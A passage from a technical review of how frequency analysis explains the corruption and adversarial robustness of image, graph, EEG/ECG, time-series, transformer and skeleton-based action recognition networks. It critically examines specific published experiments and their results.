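| One fine-tuned on noise and blur, the other on contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
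| The same, with the smoothness penalty in the noise-and-blur network | 11.7% | 25.9% |

The extra training pictures add 10 points of improvement. Dividing them between two specialists by frequency adds only 0.6 points, and the smoothness penalty adds 2.5. The penalty's benefit may depend on a second network compensating for its side effects, but Saikia and colleagues didn't try the penalty in both networks of a pair.

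On all of ImageNet, the full method had a mean corruption error of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for a plain pair of networks. Its clean error was also lower, at 22.7% compared with 24.0%. But the plain pair was not fine-tuned on noise, blur or contrast, and that fine-tuning had produced most of the improvement on 100 classes. Gaussian noise and contrast are also among the benchmark's test corruptions, and its rules discourage training on them. Without this fine-tuning, and with only the smoothness penalty added to one network, the mean corruption error was 49.7.

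Photographs of traffic in real bad weather avoid the overlap with the benchmark. The average error on these photographs fell from 16.2% for the plain pair to 14.5%. Most of the improvement was in snow and sandstorms, while the error in rain barely changed.

### A penalty for reacting to blur

*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes a method for a single network. During training, each of the first three layers processes its input twice, once as it is and once after a low-pass filter. The loss then includes the mean squared difference between the two sets of outputs:

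$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+0.2\sum_{\text{layers}}\mathrm{MSE}(a_x,a_{x'})$$

Here $a_x$ is a layer's output for the original input and $a_{x'}$ is its output for the filtered input. If the layer's output doesn't depend on fine detail, the two outputs are the same and the penalty is zero.

On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy rose from 68.33% to 68.60%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 84.82% to 84.23%. The changes were larger for some types of corruption. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points under blur, averaged over five kinds, and by 3.1 under frost, but fell by 1.9 under fog, 1.2 under reduced contrast and 1.9 under noise.

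The loss under fog and contrast fits the frequency account, but the loss under noise is the opposite of what it predicts. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points under impulse noise and changed by at most 0.3 points under the other three kinds of noise. One likely reason is that the penalty prepares a network for pictures that lack fine detail, such as blurred ones, while noise adds fine detail. The same difference appeared in the previous section between accuracy on filtered pictures and sensitivity to added waves. A layer can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its outputs, which needn't change its preference for frequencies.

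A gain of 0.27 points, with only one result per model, is too small to show that the method works. In the same comparison, training with a loss that makes the model's internal representations of same-class images more similar, and does not use frequency, reached 69.13% and also improved clean accuracy.

Methods that don't target frequencies have reached much higher accuracy. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by adding computer-generated pictures to the training set and repainting some of them in the style of artworks. They used a different network and far more pictures, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure the effect of any single change. *Suppress and Diversify* treats data augmentation as the main approach to corruption robustness and lists frequency mixing as one type, alongside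 style mixing and spatial changes.

### Removing low frequencies

Most of these methods are based on the assumption that low frequencies are safer to rely on. Şirin and colleagues found the reverse for images in which texture matters most. Deleting the lowest frequencies from training and test images improved robustness to fog and raised accuracy on clean images by up to 10%. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifying tissue samples rose from 84% to 88%, close to the 90% of a specialised model more than ten times its size. The deleted frequencies apparently carried shading and camera effects that were easy to learn but unreliable.

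The same operation also raised accuracy by 4% to 8% on photographs of ordinary objects when the background changed between training and testing, for example from grass to water. It did not help every model. On photographs of ground surfaces, CLIP lost accuracy sharply when the lowest frequencies were missing, while DINOv2 gained slightly.

Even where the deletion worked, accuracy in fog stayed well below accuracy on clean pictures, because fog also disturbs high frequencies a little and networks that had learned to use fine detail were more sensitive to this disturbance. Şirin and colleagues also had to work out how many frequencies to delete for each dataset by training a new network for every candidate number.

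## Frequency analysis of graph, time-series and text models

Researchers have also linked frequency to robustness in graphs, time series and text, but "frequency" means something different in each. On a graph, it describes how much values differ between linked nodes. In brain recordings and speech, it has its ordinary meaning of cycles per second. Theorists of text models apply Fourier analysis to the rule that turns the input into an answer, because words aren't numbers that can be split into waves.

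### The Laplacian and the graph Fourier transform

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. A signal on the graph gives each node a number. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and 0 elsewhere, and the degree matrix $D$ has each node's number of edges on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is $L=D-A$, and it measures how much a signal $x$ varies across the edges:

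$$x^\top Lx=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

The graph Fourier transform writes a signal $x$ as a sum of patterns, ordered from smooth to rough. The first pattern is the signal of length 1 with the least variation. The second has the least variation among signals of length 1 at right angles to the first, and so on. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian $L$, so multiplying one by $L$ only rescales it, $Lu_k=\lambda_ku_k$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the pattern's variation and serves as its frequency. The signal's coefficient at that frequency is $u_k^\top x$.

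For three nodes in a row, the Laplacian is

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | The same value everywhere |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1)/√2 | A slope from one end to the other |
| 3 | (1, −2, 1)/√6 | The middle node against its neighbours |

The signal (6, 0, 0) is the sum of (2, 2, 2), (3, 0, −3) and (1, −2, 1), which have energies of 12, 18 and 6. Multiplying each part's energy by its eigenvalue and adding the results gives 0 + 18 + 18 = 36, the squared difference across the first edge.

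Moving the 6 to the middle node changes the energies to 12, 0 and 24. A graph spectrum can therefore hold some information about position, unlike the amplitudes of the ordinary Fourier transform, which stayed the same when the large value moved along the list 6, 2, 2, 2. This information is incomplete, because moving the 6 to the far end gives 12, 18 and 6 again and changes only the sign of one coefficient. For signals that also change over time, researchers can combine the graph Fourier transform with the ordinary one into a joint Fourier transform.

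### Why many graph networks are low-pass filters

A typical graph network layer replaces each node's values with a weighted average of the values at that node and its neighbours, then applies a learned transformation. The averaging reduces rapid variation. On the three-node path, averaging each node equally with its neighbours turns (6, 0, 0) into (3, 2, 0), and a second round gives about (2.5, 1.7, 1). Each round keeps the constant part, halves the slope, and shrinks the roughest pattern to a sixth of its size with its sign reversed.

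*Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* (NT and Maehara, 2019) shows that this holds for most graphs. It uses a normalised Laplacian, which divides by the nodes' degrees so that all frequencies lie between 0 and 2. Averaging over the neighbours multiplies the component at frequency $\lambda$ by $1-\lambda$. If the average leaves out the node's own value, the three-node path has a frequency of exactly 2. The factor there is −1, so the roughest pattern changes sign but doesn't shrink. Including the node's own value lowers the frequencies, so that pattern shrinks too.

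The robustness claim is that averaging removes noise. If the true values vary little between neighbours and the noise at each node is independent, each round of averaging cancels much of the noise but distorts the true values slightly. NT and Maehara's bound on the total error has one term that grows with the number of rounds and one that shrinks with it, so a moderate number of rounds is best.

One experiment used three citation networks, where the task is to identify each paper's topic. The researchers added Gaussian noise to every paper's features, kept only the lowest graph frequencies, and trained a small ordinary neural network on the result. Accuracy tended to peak with the lowest 20% of frequencies, where noise did relatively little harm. In the Cora network, adding higher frequencies only lowered accuracy. This supports low-pass filtering against feature noise, but the experiment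 did not test removing papers or citations.

The result also depends on the data. Papers usually cite others on the same topic, and *Bridging the Gap Between Spectral and Spatial Domains in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls citation tasks inherently low-pass problems. It describes the most influential graph convolutions as specific to such problems. ChebNet, an older design, can produce nearly any frequency profile with enough filters. *Generalization of Graph Neural Networks is Robust to Model Mismatch* (2024) assumes low-pass networks in its proofs, because signals that differ sharply between neighbouring nodes make a network unstable and are harder to learn.

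### Attacks on edges

Changing an edge, unlike adding noise, changes the graph's frequencies. Linking the two ends of the three-node path makes a triangle, whose eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. The low frequency rises from 1 to 3, and the high one stays at 3. This happens because the new edge joins the two nodes that differ most in the slope pattern but have equal values in the rough pattern. An attacker who can choose the edge can therefore disturb low frequencies.

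On larger graphs, attacks often do the reverse. In *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) observed that edge attacks shifted high frequencies more than low ones. But they argued that a low frequency is sure to shift less than the high ones only if it lies within a "robust interval", which depends on the edge and the eigenvectors. In five datasets, only about 40% of the lowest quarter of frequencies fell inside it.

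The proof assumes a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors with no negative entries. Two such vectors can be orthogonal only if they are never both positive at the same node, so each eigenvector would have to be nonzero at only one node. This is possible only in a graph without edges. As stated, the theorem doesn't apply to real graphs, so only the experiments support the claim.

In one experiment, the attacker added or deleted a single edge near a paper the network had classified correctly. On Cora, this lowered a plain graph network's accuracy on the targeted papers from 100% to 35%. An earlier defence, GCN-SVD, keeps only the strongest low-frequency components of the graph and raised accuracy to 70%. It helped in 24 of the 25 combinations of network and dataset, so low-pass filtering has some value against these attacks. But GNNGUARD, which estimates how much each neighbour should count and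 doesn't use frequencies, did better than GCN-SVD in 23 of the 25.

Chang and colleagues then trained a plain network alongside a helper restricted to low frequencies. The helper used the graph's eigenvalues as fixed weights in one version and learned the weights in the other. The table shows accuracy before and after an attack on the whole graph.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Coauthor CS | Amazon Photo |
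|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, clean | 83.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| Plain, attacked | 77.1% | 65.4% | 79.4% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| Fixed weights, clean | 77.9% | 68.3% | 83.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed weights, attacked | 72.6% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Learned weights, clean | 82.4% | 70.6% | 85.6% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Learned weights, attacked | 79.1% | 67.0% | 80.2% | 83.7% | 94.3% |

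With fixed weights, the network lost less accuracy under attack than the plain network did on every dataset, but it still ended up less accurate because it started lower. Learned weights gave the best accuracy under attack, by about one to two points on the first four datasets. The last figure for Amazon Photo is probably an error, because it would mean that the network improved under attack, and another table in the paper gives 88.7% for the same defence under the same type of attack.

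These attacks changed edges before training and left all nodes and their features in place. Chang and colleagues leave attacks on features and nodes to future work, so their evidence does not cover missing nodes.

Others disagree about which frequencies are safest, or whether frequency is the right explanation. *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) argues that a network that keeps the middle frequencies resists attacks better than low-pass or high-pass ones. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) instead attribute the vulnerability to the weighted mean that graph networks use to combine neighbours. A single extreme value can move a mean as far as an attacker likes. If four neighbours have the value 1 and an attacker adds a false fifth with the value 101, the mean rises from 1 to 21, while the median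 stays at 1. The same averaging makes these networks low-pass and protects them from independent noise.

### Changing the spectra of brain and heart recordings

Electrical recordings of the brain (EEG) have spectra somewhat like those of photographs, with amplitude falling steadily as frequency rises. Rhythms such as alpha waves appear as narrow peaks on this slope, and researchers usually assume that networks classify the recordings by these rhythms. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) tested this assumption by changing the amplitudes and keeping the phases.

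They trained networks on unaltered recordings and tested them on three altered versions. The first kept the slope but removed the peaks, and the second flattened the slope but kept the peaks. The third, a sham version, went through the Fourier transform and back with its original amplitudes, to check that the procedure itself did not lower accuracy. The table gives the balanced accuracy of EEGNet, a small convolutional network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

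| Task | Original | Sham | Slope only | Slope flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake or asleep | 93.9% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 50.2% |
| Normal or abnormal recording | 80.4% | 80.4% | 57.8% | 70.7% |
| Imagining the left or right fist | 74.4% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 73.9% |

Flattening the slope reduced the sleep network's accuracy to chance, although all the phases were intact. It hardly affected a network that distinguished two stages of sleep, so the procedure doesn't ruin every recording. Much of what people recognise in photographs depends on phase, but the sleep network evidently depended on the amplitude spectrum. A frequency explanation is more likely to work in a task like this, where the classes differ in their spectra.

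In Bindra and Panwar's results for abnormal recordings, removing the peaks reduced performance more than flattening the slope in all nine networks that passed the sham test. Both seem to matter, the peaks somewhat more, though Bindra and Panwar emphasise the slope. A tenth network, BENDR, fell from 78.1% to 50.0% on the sham version, so its results can't show which frequencies it uses.

Flattening affected heart recordings (ECG) much as it did sleep recordings, lowering a network's balanced accuracy at detecting abnormal ones from 86.0% to 51.2%. The patients with abnormal recordings were older on average, but the drop was still 31 points after Bindra and Panwar matched patients by age and sex. As with filtered photographs, a network may also fail because altered recordings are unlike its training data. In some EEG tasks, simpler models trained directly on flattened spectra recovered part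 of their accuracy, so flattening had not removed all the useful information.

*EEG-Xplain* (2026) measures reliance by filtering one rhythm out of one EEG channel, then adding up the model's gradients along a path from the filtered recording back to the original. Since only that rhythm in that channel changes along the path, the channel's total equals the difference in the model's output with and without the rhythm. The method is therefore much like the deletion measures for images. Preprocessing can also remove a band by accident. In *Are foundation models useful feature extractors for electroencephalography analysis?* (2025), seizure detection based on the fast gamma rhythm fell to chance after a 40 Hz low-pass filter, as expected, since the filter removes much of the gamma band.

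These interventions all change frequencies throughout a recording. None deletes a few seconds or removes an electrode's signal, so they show which frequencies the networks use but not how accurate the networks remain when part of a recording is missing.

### Speech, forecasting and missing values

*Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) tested how well classifiers could identify speakers from separate frequency bands of speech. Accuracy fell as frequency rose, to 50.1% for the band from 20 to 24 kHz in one collection of recordings and 42.8% for 16 to 20 kHz in another. A pretrained speech model separated speakers nearly as well with a low-pass filter at 7.5 kHz as with the full range. The high bands still helped the classifiers, but people couldn't hear from those bands alone that two clips had the same speaker's timbre. Similarly, image networks could classify high-frequency pictures that people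 could hardly see. The bands covered whole clips, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a word drops out.

Forecasting models also favour some frequencies. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, studied large models trained on many series to predict new ones. These models often group values into patches before processing them. Yu and colleagues compared two versions of the Chronos-Bolt model on signals made of one slow and one fast wave. The version with patches of 16 values largely failed to reproduce the fast wave, while the version that processed single values did much better. In the 16-value version, the representations of slow and fast patches were nearly perpendicular, and the slow ones dominated the attention scores, which determine how much each patch influences the others. *FreIE* (2025)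 reports that even linear forecasting models favour low frequencies, so nonlinear processing can't be the only cause.

We can't infer how well a forecaster handles damaged signals from its preference for slow waves in clean ones. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on series with structural faults, including ones that disrupt regular cycles and the way channels move together. The three pretrained foundation models were among the best on clean data but had the largest errors under faults. For one of them, TimesFM, the mean squared error rose from 0.516 to an average of 163. *TS-Fault* suggests that these models are biased toward smooth, periodic signals and can't adjust when a fault breaks the pattern. That would fit a frequency explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. The average also combines all the faults, so it doesn't show how much a missing segment alone increases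 the error.

*BEDTime* (2025), a benchmark in which models match time series with verbal descriptions, included tests with missing data. Accuracy stayed fairly stable with up to 25% of the values missing and fell sharply at 50% or more. The benchmark also included noise and rescaling, but it compared accuracies without measuring the models' reliance on frequencies, so it doesn't show whether a spectrum could have predicted the drop caused by missing values.

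Taking a separate Fourier transform of each short stretch of a signal can preserve information about location. *Beyond Output-Space Calibration* (2026) tried this in a method that uses frequencies to estimate whether a classifier's answer is correct. On one group of datasets the score was 0.788, compared with 0.786 for a single transform of the whole signal, and on another group the single transform was better. But the method averages the short stretches over time, which discards most of the information about location.

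### Fourier analysis of text-like inputs

To apply Fourier analysis to text models, theorists simplify a text to a string of $n$ yes/no inputs, or bits, with the values 1 and −1. A model is then a rule $f$ that gives each string an answer, also 1 or −1. Every such rule has exactly one expansion into products of bits:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}c_S\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of positions, and a term's degree $|S|$ is the number of bits it multiplies. Low-degree terms are analogous to low frequencies.

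A related measure is average sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard formula that connects it to the expansion:

$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\sum_S |S|\,c_S^2$$

In a majority vote of three bits, no single flip changes the result if all three bits are equal. In the other six of the eight strings, flipping either of the two majority bits changes it. The average number of single flips that change the result is therefore 12/8 = 1.5. The formula gives the same value. All four nonzero coefficients have square 1/4, so the three single-bit terms contribute 3/4 in total and the triple term contributes another 3/4.

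| Rule | Expansion | Average sensitivity | Answers changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | $x_1$ | 1 | 10.0% |
| Majority of three | $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$ | 1.5 | 13.6% |
| Parity of three | $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 24.4% |

Parity depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd, so flipping any single bit changes it. For the last column, each bit is replaced by a random bit with probability 0.2. The share of answers that change is $\tfrac12\big(1-\sum_S0.8^{|S|}c_S^2\big)$. High-degree terms shrink fastest under this noise, so rules made mostly of low-degree terms are more stable.

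Here the frequencies are those of the rule, not the input, as with Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' function frequency. A preference for low sensitivity is therefore closer to spectral bias than to the frequency account.

### Low-sensitivity transformers and robustness

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers, the design behind most language models, learn less sensitive rules than LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Hahn and Rofin offer a mathematical reason. On long strings, a transformer can compute a highly sensitive rule only if its parameters are so finely balanced that tiny random changes to them alter many answers. To the extent that training avoids such parameters, it favours less sensitive rules.

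Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The effect of small parameter changes grew steadily with string length for parity, but was far smaller and barely grew for majority and the first bit. When they trained transformers on part of a random rule over ten bits, the transformers filled in the rest with a less sensitive rule than the true one.

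*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a similar bias for transformers with random parameters. But its theory also predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn the first-bit rule, although they do learn it at practical input lengths.

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, connect this bias to robustness. They prove that if no string has more than $s$ sensitive bits, and each bit is kept with probability $\rho$ and otherwise replaced, then noise changes the answer with probability at most $\tfrac12(1-\rho^{s^2})$. The bound is loose. With $\rho=0.8$, it gives 29.5% for the majority of three bits, where the true figure is 13.6%. At the same $\rho$, it is practically 50% when $s=10$.

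In tests on real text, adding Gaussian noise to the numerical representation of one token (a word or part of a word) at a time changed an LSTM's answers more often than a transformer's. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the answer changed in 15% of cases for the LSTM and 0.2% for the transformer. On pairs of questions, the figures were 9% and 3%.

Vasudeva and colleagues tested robustness mainly on images, though. Vision transformers were less sensitive than convolutional networks to noise in single patches, and more accurate on almost all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The two architectures differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained transformers to be less sensitive, either by adding noise to training images or by penalising changes in the output when one patch was noisy. This improved accuracy, particularly under noise and blur. The result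 is good evidence that training for stability helps, although training with noise had already made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to noise and some kinds of blur. The result doesn't show that sensitivity explains robustness to everything else.

Adding noise to a single token or patch resembles occlusion in that it changes one place and leaves the rest intact. But Vasudeva and colleagues deliberately kept the changed token close to the original, whereas deletion removes it entirely. Their text experiments didn't delete tokens, and CIFAR-10-C doesn't remove parts of images.

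Low sensitivity can also be a disadvantage. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026) trained models on strings with some bits randomly altered, rather than missing, and tested whether they had learned the rule for clean strings. Transformers learned some parity and majority rules that depend on only a few bits, where LSTMs failed, but transformers typically failed on random rules. Noise weakens the high-degree terms in the training data, so the best rule for noisy strings is often less sensitive than the true one, and the transformers' bias pushes them further towards low sensitivity.

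An average over positions also hides which tokens matter. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured the influence of each token in 256-token texts on GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they held at least half of it. The first and last tokens had the most influence. The paper contrasts the five to ten tokens with a theoretical limit of 1,024, but this comparison means little because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total.

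Vasudeva and colleagues found that influence was spread much more evenly across tokens in their RoBERTa model, except for the special token that marks the start of a text. The difference may come from the methods. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small model from scratch and counted changed answers, while Haris and colleagues measured the effect of very small changes. If influence is as concentrated as Haris and colleagues found, the harm from a missing token should depend heavily on its position, and two models with the same average sensitivity could react very differently to the same missing token.

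## The same analysis applied to moving human skeletons

A moving skeleton is a graph signal that changes over time, so it has frequencies from joint to joint as well as in time. Tanaka and colleagues used both to extend Yin and colleagues' method from photographs to graph networks that recognise actions from joint positions. They measured each network's sensitivity and each corruption's spectrum, then checked whether the two together could explain the network's accuracy. The two explained accuracy under noise and lost frames, but not when body parts were hidden.

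### Joints, bones and motion

The data come from NTU RGB+D, a collection of 56,880 skeleton sequences of people performing 60 actions, such as eating, falling and shaking hands. A depth camera recorded each person as 25 joints with three coordinates each. Tanaka and colleagues trained on 40,320 sequences and tested on 16,560 sequences of other people. They resampled every sequence to 64 frames by interpolating linearly between known frames.

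Each network received one of four features:

| Feature | Values in each frame |
|---|---|
| Joint | The position of every joint |
| Joint motion | How far every joint moves before the next frame |
| Bone | The position of every joint minus that of a connected joint |
| Bone motion | How much every bone value changes before the next frame |

Subtracting each frame from the next multiplies the amplitude of a wave with $l$ cycles in $T$ frames by $2|\sin(\pi l/T)|$, so a constant disappears and the fastest wave doubles. Bones are differences between connected joints, so using them has a similar effect along the body. Their total squared length is the quantity $x^\top Lx$ from the previous section, in which each component's energy is weighted in proportion to its graph frequency. Joint positions, much like photographs, have most of their energy at low frequencies, both over time and along the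 body, while bone motion has more at high frequencies.

### Training and scoring

The first network, ST-GCN, is a standard baseline from 2018. It alternates graph layers, which combine the values of connected joints, with ordinary convolutions along time. The second, TCA-GCN, was among the most accurate at the time. Tanaka and colleagues trained each network separately on each feature, once with standard training and once with adversarial training. For adversarial training, they used a method that needs less computation because it reuses each gradient to update both the attack and the network.

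The attack limited the size of the whole perturbation to three times the length of the person's head. Spread evenly over 25 joints and 64 frames, a perturbation of that size moves each joint by only 0.075 head lengths per frame. The attacked sequence also goes through the interpolation, which smooths out some of the jitter.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean sequences by 5.5 to 11.7 points:

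| | ST-GCN, standard | ST-GCN, adversarial | TCA-GCN, standard | TCA-GCN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 82.1% |
| Joint motion | 84.8% | 73.1% | 86.7% | 77.2% |
| Bone | 85.4% | 79.7% | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Bone motion | 84.4% | 76.0% | 86.3% | 78.4% |

These gaps would distort a comparison under corruption because the adversarially trained network would start with lower accuracy. Tanaka and colleagues therefore corrupted only sequences that both versions of a network classified correctly before corruption. Both versions then start at 100%, and every later error comes from the corruption. On these sequences, the adversarially trained ST-GCN on joint positions kept 61.2% accuracy under attacks of three head lengths, compared with 6.0% for the version with standard training.

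The scores are therefore accuracies on the shared sequences only. For ST-GCN on joint positions, these sequences make up between 65% and 80% of the test set, so even a perfect score would mean at most 80% correct overall.

### The joint Fourier transform

For each coordinate, a sequence is a table $X$ with one row per joint and one column per frame. The joint Fourier transform applies the graph Fourier transform to every column and then the ordinary one to every row:

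$$\mathrm{JFT}(X)=U^\top XW$$

The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of the skeleton's Laplacian, and $W$ holds the waves in time. Written out, the coefficient at spatial frequency $k$ and temporal frequency $l$ is

$$\widehat X_{k,l}=\sum_{n}\sum_{t}u_k(n)\,X_{n,t}\,e^{-2\pi i lt/T}$$

The spatial axis describes how much values differ between connected joints, and the temporal axis describes how fast those values change. When the whole body sways slowly, both frequencies are low. When the whole body shakes, the temporal frequency is high and the spatial frequency is low. An elbow that trembles while the shoulder and hand stay still adds high frequencies on both axes.

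*A Time-Vertex Signal Processing Framework* (Grassi, Loukas and colleagues, 2017) lists the transform's main properties. The transform loses no information, and the order of its two steps doesn't matter. With the time waves scaled by $1/\sqrt T$, it also preserves energy. Only a signal with the same value at every joint in every frame has frequency zero on both axes.

Suppose an arm of three joints in a row is recorded for four frames, and the hand is displaced by 6 in only one of them. In the previous section, this displacement, (6, 0, 0), had energies of 12, 18 and 6 at the three graph frequencies. A change that lasts one frame has equal energy at all four temporal frequencies, so each temporal frequency gets a quarter of these energies, which is 3, 4.5 and 1.5. If the hand stays displaced for all four frames, the energy at each graph frequency is four times as large, so the spatial proportions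 are the same, but all the energy is at temporal frequency zero.

The time transform also treats the sequence as a loop, with the first frame following the last. Someone who walks across the room then appears to jump back to where they started, which adds fast waves that aren't part of the movement.

Tanaka and colleagues made the heat map as for images, but with a signal $F_{k,l}$ of size 1 that has a single joint frequency:

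$$X'=I(X)+r\,v\,F_{k,l}$$

Here $I(X)$ is the interpolated sequence, $r$ is again the random sign, and the strength $v$ is 0.5, 1.5 or 3. (For most temporal frequencies, a real-valued wave also needs the mirror-image coefficient, which the formula omits.) Each cell of the map shows the error rate on 1,000 test sequences. At strength 3, a wave spread over 25 joints and 64 frames typically changes a coordinate by 0.075, somewhat more than the strongest Gaussian noise in the later tests.

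### Slow or fast changes?

According to the paper's results section, the standard networks were sensitive to slow changes in time, at both low and high spatial frequencies, and barely sensitive to fast ones. Networks that received motion features were more sensitive to high frequencies than those that received positions. Adversarial training reduced sensitivity, most of all where spatial and temporal frequencies were both high.

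In the conclusion, however, Tanaka and colleagues call the standard networks sensitive to high-frequency perturbations. The two statements agree only if "high" refers to the spatial axis. Their own noise settings support the results section on this point. For a later test, they filtered Gaussian noise to two frequencies at one end of an axis and chose its strength so that one of the two ST-GCN versions scored about 80%:

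| Noise | Joint | Joint motion | Bone | Bone motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow in time | 31 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| Fast in time | 77 | 19 | 24 | 14 |
| Smooth along the body | 17 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Rough along the body | 77 | 20 | 5.9 | 4.8 |

Fast noise had to be between 2.4 and 23 times as strong as slow noise to reach this level. The ratios are rough, because the version that scored 80% may not be the same in every cell. But a network that was particularly vulnerable to fast changes should have needed less fast noise than slow noise.

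The spectra of successful attacks resembled those on CIFAR-10. Perturbations against the standard networks were spread over many frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained networks were mostly low-frequency. The exception was bone motion, where the adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable at high frequencies.

### The missing trade-off

On images, adversarial training had made networks more robust to noise but less robust to fog, which mostly changes low frequencies. Tanaka and colleagues looked for a similar loss of robustness by adding filtered Gaussian noise to the skeletons. They varied the strength of the noise, then the width of the band, and then filtered the noise along both axes at once. The adversarially trained ST-GCN did better than the standard one in nearly every test, at low frequencies as well as high ones. In the remaining cases, such as slow noise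 in bone motion, the two were about equal.

Tanaka and colleagues do not establish the reason, but they suspect it is the difference between convolutional and graph networks. They argue that the features have quite different spectra, yet none shows the trade-off, not even joint positions, whose spectrum resembles that of photographs.

This argument has problems. ST-GCN is convolutional along time, so the network type can't easily explain why the trade-off is missing on that axis. Data with similar spectra can also produce different weaknesses, as *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) confirmed for the photographs of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

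Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Yin and colleagues counted errors on all test pictures, so their adversarially trained network started with a clean accuracy of 87% and the standard one with 96%. If we divide each accuracy by the network's clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network still does worse under fog, keeping about 84% of its clean accuracy while the standard network keeps 93%. Under reduced contrast, it keeps about 88% and the standard network 85%, so its disadvantage there disappears. Dividing is not quite the same as selecting shared examples, but both remove the standard network's advantage in clean accuracy.

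Filtered noise also differs from fog. Yin and colleagues' fog-noise network resisted random slow waves but still did worse in real fog. The skeleton networks may likewise resist random slow noise but fail under orderly slow changes, such as a tilted camera or a person with unusually long arms. A fairer test of the architecture would train an image-style convolutional network on the same skeletons and score it the same way.

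### Gaussian noise

For each corruption $C$, Tanaka and colleagues averaged the spectrum of the change it makes to the network's input, $|\mathrm{JFT}(I(C(X))-I(X))|$. Gaussian noise mostly produced slow changes in the joint feature and fast ones in joint motion. The interpolation probably explains the slow changes, since it averages neighbouring frames, and the differencing explains the fast ones.

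On joint positions, the heat maps showed the standard networks to be vulnerable to slow changes and the adversarially trained ones to be more robust everywhere. The prediction was therefore that adversarial training would help, and it did so for both networks, all four features and all three strengths of noise. At the highest strength, a standard deviation of 0.05, the scores were:

| | ST-GCN, standard | ST-GCN, adversarial | TCA-GCN, standard | TCA-GCN, adversarial |
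|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 42.5% | 98.8% | 59.8% | 96.8% |
| Joint motion | 19.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 65.7% |
| Bone | 10.9% | 97.1% | 20.1% | 90.6% |
| Bone motion | 1.3% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 71.9% |

The gains are very large, but an improvement was easy to predict. The frequency account predicts that a network more robust at nearly every frequency will do better whatever the corruption's spectrum. The result therefore can't distinguish this account from the simpler idea that adversarial training protects against small changes spread over the whole input.

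The differences between features are more informative. Standard networks did worse on motion than on the corresponding positions, as their greater sensitivity to high frequencies would suggest. But differencing also doubles the variance of independent noise in joint motion and quadruples it in bone motion, while the real movement between frames is small. Motion features might therefore do badly because the signal is so weak relative to the noise, whatever the noise's frequency.

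### Lost frames

In the frame-loss test, Tanaka and colleagues deleted frames at random and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. Adversarial training gave the higher score in 20 of 24 comparisons, and in two of the other four the difference was at most half a point. The exception was TCA-GCN on bone motion at loss rates of 0.4 and 0.6:

| Bone motion | 40% lost | 60% lost | 80% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
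| TCA-GCN, standard | 92.7% | 79.7% | 59.6% |
| TCA-GCN, adversarial | 87.9% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| ST-GCN, standard | 93.1% | 81.3% | 55.7% |
| ST-GCN, adversarial | 95.9% | 92.3% | 80.1% |

At these two rates, the lost frames changed more of the low spatial frequencies and the middle to high temporal ones. The heat map shows that the standard TCA-GCN was the more robust version in exactly that region. This result supports the frequency account better than the Gaussian noise result does, because the account explains why the version that is usually more robust did worse here.

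Still, the explanation came after the result, and it rests on comparing charts by eye. Multiplying each corruption's energy by the network's sensitivity and summing the products would have shown whether the order should reverse at 60% and flip back at 80%. Tanaka and colleagues also describe the two architectures' heat maps as similar, yet ST-GCN shows no reversal on the same feature, which the explanation can account for only if the maps differ in the region that matters.

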